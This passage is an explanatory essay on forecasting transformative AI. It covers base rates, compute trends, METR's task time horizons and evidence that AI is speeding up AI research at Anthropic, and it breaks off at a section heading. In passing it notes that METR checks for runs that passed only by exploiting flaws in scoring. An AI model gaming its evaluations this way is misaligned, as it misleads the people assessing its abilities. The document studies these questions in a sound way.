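A reader of the forum copy of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that building AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the prior "useless". Davidson's report partly answers this. The trials are a convenience, and one can instead spread probability over the total effort that AGI might need. He also found that a model requiring several separate advances gave similar figures, provided he assumed nothing about how many remained. But neither point justifies the choice of 1 in 300. Davidson called all his arguments for it "fairly weak" and said that reasonable people could differ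 by a factor of three or more in either direction. He proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but did not carry out the test, so nobody knows whether events that the method puts at 8% happen about 8% of the time.

### The burden of proof

Many people feel, as Karnofsky once did, that a claim as large as transformative AI by 2035 needs exceptional evidence. He suggests that people who call a claim "too wild" usually have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely, whatever the arguments in its favour. A forecaster can then estimate the probability that this simple view implies and ask how much evidence would overcome it.

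The base rate least favourable to short timelines comes from the length of human history. Karnofsky estimated a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century for humanity, largely because of AI. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

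Karnofsky answers that some centuries are more likely to be important than others. For most of human history populations were tiny and technology barely accumulated, but the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all the earlier ones together. If a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy will begin at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most. This is a fair reply to the figure of 1 in 10 million. But the resulting probability is still about a hundredth of Karnofsky's own estimate, as he acknowledges, and it applies to a whole century rather than the nine years covered by the claim about 2035.

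A sceptic can also point to economic growth. World output has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and AI that automated research might raise that to 100% a year or more. If such a change were close, some acceleration should already be visible, and in 2021 Karnofsky saw none in the richest countries. He thought this a reasonable argument, especially against dates of 2036 or earlier. But he replied that growth accelerated over most of recorded history, so the steady last two centuries may be the exception. Projecting the longer trend forward gives growth above 30% a year at some time between 2043 and 2065. This supports the case for transformative AI this century but offers little support for 2035.

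Other sceptics would rather wait until a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts has reached a consensus. Karnofsky sympathises with their worry that the people making these forecasts are few, similar to one another and inclined to exaggerate their own place in history. But he thinks that there may be no time to wait, that publicising the claim is the best way to attract a refutation, and that anyone who always waits for consensus will never notice anything important early. These are good reasons to investigate and prepare, but they do not make transformative AI by 2035 any more likely.

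### How evidence replaces the base rate

Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must be to move a forecaster from a base rate to a given probability. The forecaster converts the base rate to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and multiplies those odds by the strength of the evidence. That strength is how many times likelier the evidence would be if transformative AI were coming by 2035 than if it were not. If we treat AGI and transformative AI as the same event for simplicity, Ana needs evidence of strength 27 to get from 2.4% to her 40%. Starting from 11%, she needs a strength of about 5, and from 38% she needs almost no evidence. Ben needs a strength of about 2 to get from 2.4% to his 5%.

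| Strength of the evidence | Starting from 2.4% | Starting from 11% | Starting from 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 2.4% | 11% | 38% |
| 10 | 20% | 56% | 86% |
| 100 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 99% | over 99% |

When the evidence is weak, two people who interpret it the same way can still reach very different estimates because they chose different reference classes. The choice of reference class hardly matters if the evidence has a strength of 1,000. Reaching that strength is harder than it looks because strengths multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Five high test scores by the same AI system are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Evidence can also lower the estimate. A finding that is ten times more likely if transformative AI is not coming by 2035 than if it is would reduce an estimate of 11% to about 1%.

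Direct evidence sometimes makes a base rate unnecessary. Davidson gives the example of an iPhone whose release date Apple has already announced. Forecasters also don't need a base rate to predict how many transistors will fit on a chip, because engineers can measure the number each year and extend the trend. A large settlement on Mars would need years of visible preparation, so a forecaster who sees none can rule it out for the near future. In 2021 Davidson thought that AI's obvious shortcomings also ruled out AGI in the next few years, and that his method's near-term figures were therefore too high.

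By late 2026, forecasters could measure much more, including the computing power behind each system and the length of the tasks it could complete. Those measurements deserve more weight than a guess of 1 in 300, but they are less useful than the transistor count because nobody has established what amount of computing power or what task length corresponds to transformative AI.

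## Extrapolate computing power and measured abilities

Forecasters have extrapolated trends in the computing power that goes into AI systems and in the systems' measured abilities. For each trend, they choose the level that would count as transformative AI and estimate the year the trend would reach it.

### How much computation it might take

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast based on computing power in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. Developers measure the computation used to train an AI system in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. No transformative system existed to measure, so Cotra used biological comparisons. She estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, which adds up to about 10^24 over the first 30 years of life, or about a billion seconds. At the other extreme,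 all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history together did roughly 10^41.

She put most of her probability on figures in between, for artificial networks about as large as a brain. These figures vary enormously with the kind of training. A network that gets feedback after every word needs far less computation than one that gets feedback on a plan only after a week.

To turn computation into a date, Cotra assumed that

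- a dollar would buy twice as many operations every two and a half years
- a developer would spend $1 billion on one system in 2025 and double that every two years, up to 1% of US output
- better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.

For each future year, she estimated the largest training run anyone would pay for, then added up the probability she had given to transformative AI needing that much computing power or less. The total passed 50% in about 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, largely because she had come to think that AI trained on short tasks such as programming could speed up AI research enough to be transformative.

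The inputs have since grown much faster than Cotra assumed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. That growth reflects both cheaper computing and higher spending, which together came to about 1.9-fold a year in Cotra's forecast. The gap between forecast and estimate is larger for algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the computation needed for a given result halves in under five months.

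Suppose a developer can now afford 10^26 operations for one system, and transformative AI would take 10^32 with today's algorithms. Multiplied together, Cotra's three rates give about 2.5-fold growth a year, which would close the millionfold gap in 15 years. The recent rates give 15-fold growth a year, which would close it in five.

| Operations needed with today's algorithms | Date at Cotra's 2020 rates | Date at the recent rates |
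|---|---|---|
| 10^32 | 2042 | early 2032 |
| 10^36 | 2052 | mid-2035 |

At recent rates, a forecaster who underestimates the requirement by a factor of 10,000 is wrong about the date by only three and a half years. Fast trends are so persuasive because they make not knowing the requirement seem almost harmless.

But the 15-fold figure is less certain than either of the estimates it combines. Ho and colleagues estimated how much less computation a developer needs to match an old result, and those savings may not apply to abilities that no system has yet. The computation used in training runs has also grown more slowly than chip sales. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4,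 which OpenAI released in March 2023, are around 2 × 10^25, so three years of progress took less than a fivefold increase in training computation.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, and says that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation have typically been too high. Outsiders who extrapolate from such estimates may therefore start with too high a figure. Cotra's lowest anchor has also failed if we take it literally, since GPT-4 used about 20 times the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood and did not transform the economy. She had given that anchor only 5% of her probability.

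### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR measures what finished systems can do, without considering computation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its task time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate. When a system with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it is usually several times faster than a person.

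METR starts by paying people to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. Where it has no reliable times, it estimates how long the task would take.

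Each AI system then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for runs that passed only by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p(t)* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours, and still succeeds at a fifth of 32-hour tasks. The curve is an average over tasks of very uneven difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

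The original 170 tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228, raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, the set soon became too easy to measure the best systems precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's latest update on the subject, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

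The horizon's growth rate is better established than its level. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR saw signs of a four-month doubling time in 2024, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the enlarged task set, gives a recent doubling time of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Modelling choices also affect the horizon estimates, and METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent ones by up to 20%.

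Part of the speed-up may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading systems passed through that easier range in about 2023 and 2024, just when the doubling time seemed to shorten. But their horizons kept growing fast afterwards. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in three of four other measures of ability, at about the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The exception was a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, which is unlike the work that recent training has concentrated on.

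### From three hours to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. If the best measured system in May 2026 has an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, reaching 2,000 hours requires a 645-fold increase, or about 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take a little over three years.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates a later starting value that nobody measured directly. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, to reconstruct what METR's chart would have shown on September 1, and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam believes this number badly overstates what AI can do, but people extending METR's trend would use it.

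| Starting value | Doublings needed | One every 4 months | One every 7 months | One every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 h 6 min, May 2026 | 9.3 | mid-2029 | late 2031 | September 2035 |
| 26.7 h, September 2026 | 6.2 | autumn 2028 | spring 2030 | late 2032 |

The 12-month column shows slower growth than the trend METR has found since 2019. From the May starting value, a forecaster who expects year-long tasks to arrive after 2035 has to assume that the doubling time will rise from a few months to over a year almost at once. Errors in the starting value matter much less. If the true horizon in May was 2.3 times shorter, reaching year-long tasks would take 1.2 more doublings, which add about five months at the fastest rate and 14 at the slowest.

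*METR Time Horizons* expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, possibly back to a doubling time of seven months. Companies had been raising their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer reinforces what works, from a very small base. Such spending can grow tenfold a year while it is a small part of the total, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total.

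### The break in OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published another record that bears on the pace. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of a text, called a token, across an enormous collection of writing. Later training, including reinforcement learning, turns it into a system that can carry out tasks. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave the right token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04.

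Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this number is the key to progress in AI, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these results for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. In terms of probabilities, the typical chance that a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. (These are increases on the previous level, so 50% would become about 58%.)

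Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computation and data, would have suggested a slowdown. One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which the next section discusses. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep line should flatten when the backlog runs out. One company's record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and an improvement over a few months is weak evidence for extrapolating nine years.

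The record may also contain a measurement error. Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code was small. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that. This change came in 2024, so it might explain some of the flat stretch but cannot explain the fall since February 2026.

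Other measures of ability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well can match one that has better pretraining but reasons less effectively. Loss reflects only pretraining and, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on reinforcement learning.

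Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the company's progress came from later training. Over the same period, METR's time horizon kept doubling every few months. Pretraining and later training now both seem to be producing improvements, which makes an early slowdown less likely. There is still no reason to think that anyone can say what loss corresponds to transformative AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

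### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, but most work has neither. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it only had to pass automatic tests. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined a well-known test in which AI fixes bugs in real software projects, and found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

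Epoch AI assigned its own staff's work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of abilities. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The same systems complete software tasks lasting a day or more and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

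The most damaging comparison is Naam's, which uses data that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn of 2026 on how AI performed in their employees' own research and engineering. At 80% success, the central estimates are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Part of the gap arises because Naam compares the best model from any company with each company's own. For the same models, the ratios are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

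Starting from 12 minutes in September 2026, AI needs 13.3 doublings to reach 2,000 hours. It gets there in early 2031 if each doubling takes four months, in mid-2034 if each takes seven, and at the end of 2039 if each takes twelve. If the trend holds, even a hundredfold error in the starting value leaves two of the three dates before 2035. Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, is therefore more important. That is a short period, but if AI's performance on real work improves more slowly than its test scores, the gap will widen every year and METR's doubling times are the wrong ones to use.

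Several objections to Naam deserve some weight. Anthropic had released no comparable data, and its models may do better. Employees also ask for things that turn out to be impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests in a category are impossible, no system can reach 80% on them, so a low horizon partly reflects the requests. This could greatly distort the level of the horizon. It explains slow growth less well, unless employees asked for harder things because AI had improved, which is quite likely.

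The trend also comes almost entirely from software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other activities, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential growth but very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's time horizon in a domain is 100 times shorter than in software, it needs 6.6 more doublings to reach the same length. At seven months per doubling, that takes almost four years, so a late-2031 date for software would become the second half of 2035 for the other domain.

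### Whether a year-long task amounts to a job

The 2,000-hour figure is a convention. Nobody has shown that a system able to complete a year-long software task could replace a programmer, let alone a hospital manager.

METR's human completion times come from people new to the task. An employee who has worked on a project for years knows why colleagues rejected an earlier design and whom to ask about an odd file, and may finish in an hour what takes a newcomer a day. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work by a new contractor than by an experienced employee. The tasks also leave out dealing with other people, which is a large part of a job.

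An 80% success rate may also be too low, because an employer would probably not keep someone who failed at one project in five. METR does not report horizons at 99% success, since it would need many more short tasks to measure them, but the curve given earlier allows a rough estimate. If *b* is 1, the 99% horizon is about 25 times shorter than the 80% horizon, so reaching 2,000 hours takes another 4.6 doublings. Starting from the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, the three dates become early 2031, mid-2034 and spring 2040. People aren't 99% reliable on year-long projects either, so this standard is probably too strict for the longest tasks, but it is more reasonable for the short, routine tasks that fill most working days.

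Task length may be the wrong measure of whether AI can do a job. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, many jobs contain few long tasks. A claims handler may settle a dozen cases a day and never have one that takes longer than an afternoon. If length were all that mattered, AI should already be able to do many such jobs. Epoch's trial suggests that AI falls short on quality, context or judgment, for which nobody has a trend line.

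*AI 2027* uses a different argument, which leads to earlier dates. Given enough time, skilled people can finish projects of almost any length, because they notice their mistakes and change their plans. An AI system that learned to do this as well as they do would have an unlimited horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes unlimited, so if AI is going to match people at long projects, the doubling time must get shorter at some point. If the next doubling takes seven months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon passes 2,000 hours around the end of 2029 instead of late 2031. The doubling times add up to 7/0.1, or 70 months, so the horizon becomes unlimited in early 2032.

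This argument partly assumes its conclusion, because a sceptic can reply that AI may never learn to correct its own course that well. METR's 2025 paper also found that a constant doubling time fitted the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Both sides are guessing about task lengths that nobody has tested. METR can reliably measure tasks of up to two working days, and the extrapolation runs to 125 times that length.

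A system that could complete any year-long software project would come close only to the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, the first milestone on the way to a transformed economy. A forecaster who gets 2031 from the table has a date for such a system, but needs separate reasons to believe that research, other professions and physical work will follow by 2035.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

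All these trends depend on money and effort that have also grown exponentially. If the computing power of the chips sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, it will be about 3,800 times as high in 2035 as in 2026. Even if chips deliver 40% more computing per dollar every year, buyers would have to spend about 185 times as much. If they now spend $300 billion a year, they would spend $55 trillion in 2035, nearly half of what the world currently produces. Unless AI makes the economy much larger first, growth in computing has to slow well before 2035, even without the limits on finance and energy that a later section examines.

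Better algorithms could make up for some of this, but researchers need computing power to run the experiments that produce them. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress. Slower growth in chips would probably slow gains in algorithmic efficiency too.

A slowdown causes less delay if it begins later or follows a faster trend, because fewer doublings remain. Suppose the 80% horizon keeps doubling every four months until the end of 2028 and every 12 months after that. Starting from May 2026, eight of the 9.3 doublings needed to reach 2,000 hours happen before the slowdown, and the horizon gets there in the spring of 2030, less than a year later than it would without the slowdown. If the doubling time before the slowdown is seven months, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in the autumn of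 2033, a delay of about two years. Starting from OpenAI's 12 minutes with the same seven-month doubling time, only four doublings happen before the slowdown and more than nine remain, which puts the date in 2038.

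## Estimate how much AI speeds up AI research

AI now does some of the research that produces better AI, so progress may speed up as AI improves. Forecasters who extend the past trend assume that whatever produced it will continue unchanged, so they may predict a date that is too late.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Suppose AI systems do nearly all of a company's research. They find a more efficient algorithm, and the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. The larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner, which enlarges the workforce again. This loop is often called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. But ideas also get harder to find, which works against the loop. Researchers use up the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before.

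Let *g* be the number of times more research the company does each month after a doubling of efficiency, and let *d* be the number of times more work the next doubling needs. If the last doubling took *T* months, the next one takes

*T* × *d*/*g*

Progress accelerates if *g* is greater than *d*, and slows down if *d* is greater than *g*.

Suppose the first doubling takes five months and *g* is 2. If *d* is 1.6, the next doublings take 4 months, 3.2 months and so on. The company completes ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, in 22 months. If *d* is 2.5, the next doublings take 6.3 months and 7.8 months, and ten doublings take almost 14 years.

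Taken literally, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 25 months in the fast case. Real companies would hit some limit on efficiency, and they have to train a new model before they benefit from a new algorithm. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added this training step to the AI Futures Model in August, which lowered the model's probability of very fast acceleration. The slow case doesn't rule out transformative AI by 2035, since the first few doublings might be enough.

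No company has automated nearly all of its research yet. For now, forecasters try to estimate the AI-driven acceleration, which is how many times faster AI progresses because AI systems help with the research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data covered unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try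 those models and had no chance to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

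Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump with no lasting change in the rate, which the public models alone could suggest. However, Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

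METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

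### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

Lifland and colleagues estimate from these figures that AI currently makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Speed-ups multiply, so giving AI 80% of a doubling means raising 2 to the power 0.8:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 for AI, and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 for everything else

Multiplying 1.74 by 1.15 gives the twofold total. With the same 80% share, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 to 2.4, and the all-developer estimate of 1.4 corresponds to 1.3.

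A 1.7-fold acceleration of progress requires AI to make researchers much more than 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, using a doubling for simplicity. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from larger training runs. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and training runs did not grow any faster, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, or 2.5 times as fast if they had supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

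Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so speeding up the discovery of algorithms two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff reported an average speed-up of about 12 times in October. The two figures are close, but both are very rough, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

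### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts in November mainly because of the METR report. It used several methods to estimate when AI research would be fully automated, a milestone it calls the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
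| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The same, keeping only those that also had a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

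The two research-taste dates are only two months apart. One of them ignores uncertainty about the inputs, and whether it is the earlier or the later date depends on which way that uncertainty shifts the estimate. For the capabilities index, the December date assumes that staff reports are accurate, while the July date assumes that AI automated almost nothing a year ago and that all the speed-up is recent. In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives within about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the feedback loop.

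After weighing these results, all the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder, a much easier milestone, had been January 2030. Halstead's had been January 2029 and Kokotajlo's November 2027. In under three months, Lifland went from expecting AI to take over coding in 2030 to expecting it to take over all of research in 2027.

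Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the earliest dates, the AI Futures Model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 at less than 4%. To think the acceleration more likely than not, someone who starts from 4% needs evidence that is more than 24 times as likely to appear if the acceleration happened as if it didn't. METR's report could be evidence that strong, but outsiders can't tell without the redacted material. The model may also have been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the faulty assumptions but reached no firm conclusion.

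The table makes the case look stronger than it is. Several methods use data from the same company, and some use the same staff reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates. The February 2027 date comes from keeping only the small minority of simulations in which AI had already improved unusually fast. In a typical one of these, AI's research taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. If METR's estimate is too high, those are the wrong simulations to keep. However, most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration from automation. Including it would make their dates earlier.

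Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The difference between those dates hardly affects a forecast about 2035, which depends much more on whether the acceleration is real and will continue.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

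In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the threshold.

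On November 9, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, it announced that the company itself had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

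The announcement is therefore a forecast. Anthropic knows more about its future models than any outsider and could face legal trouble for misleading investors, but it may also benefit if investors believe its progress is accelerating. Since METR had already seen much of the company's internal data, the announcement adds only a little to METR's report.

### Experiments need chips

A researcher who has ten times as many ideas still has to test them, and experiments take computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

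software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If AI doubles the labour and the company buys no more chips, progress speeds up only 1.46-fold (2^0.55). The feedback loop also weakens. With *d* at 1.6 as before, *g* falls from 2 to 1.46, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 5.5 months instead of 4, and progress slows down.

Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, and that this extra computing power accounts for much of the acceleration METR attributed to AI. On this view, AI's own share is below 50%. For example, if labour and research computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect. AI's share is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%, which implies an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.4 times (2^0.44).

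METR's finding about training computation doesn't settle this, because a company can spend more on experiments without its training runs growing any faster. But Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, and the size of the effect depends on how many chips Anthropic actually moved to research. The extra chips could also count as an effect of AI, since Anthropic would have had less use for them without it.

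A forecast depends on whether the supply of chips can keep up. In the example above, research computing power would have to grow by about 22% per doubling of efficiency, or roughly 60% a year, to keep progress from slowing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has recently grown much faster, at 2.5-fold a year. So a shortage of chips need not stop the loop in the next few years, but it could in the early 2030s if growth in spending stalls. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

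### Faster coding and slower research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. But writing code is only part of research. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 56% as long, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as productive.

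Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it. A reader of the forum copy of Kwa's note pointed out that the strict version of the bottleneck argument would also limit the amount of code. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and that work used to take half the time, the amount of code could at most have doubled. It rose eightfold, so either the other work limits output less strictly than that or much of the new code is worth less. Another reader's experience supports the second explanation, since AI let people test more product ideas at lower cost, but they found good ones about as often as before.

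This is a strong objection to treating lines of code as a measure of research. It is weaker against METR's main estimate, which starts from how fast the finished models improved, so it already reflects any time researchers lost waiting for experiments or pursuing bad ideas.

### How much to trust people's own estimates

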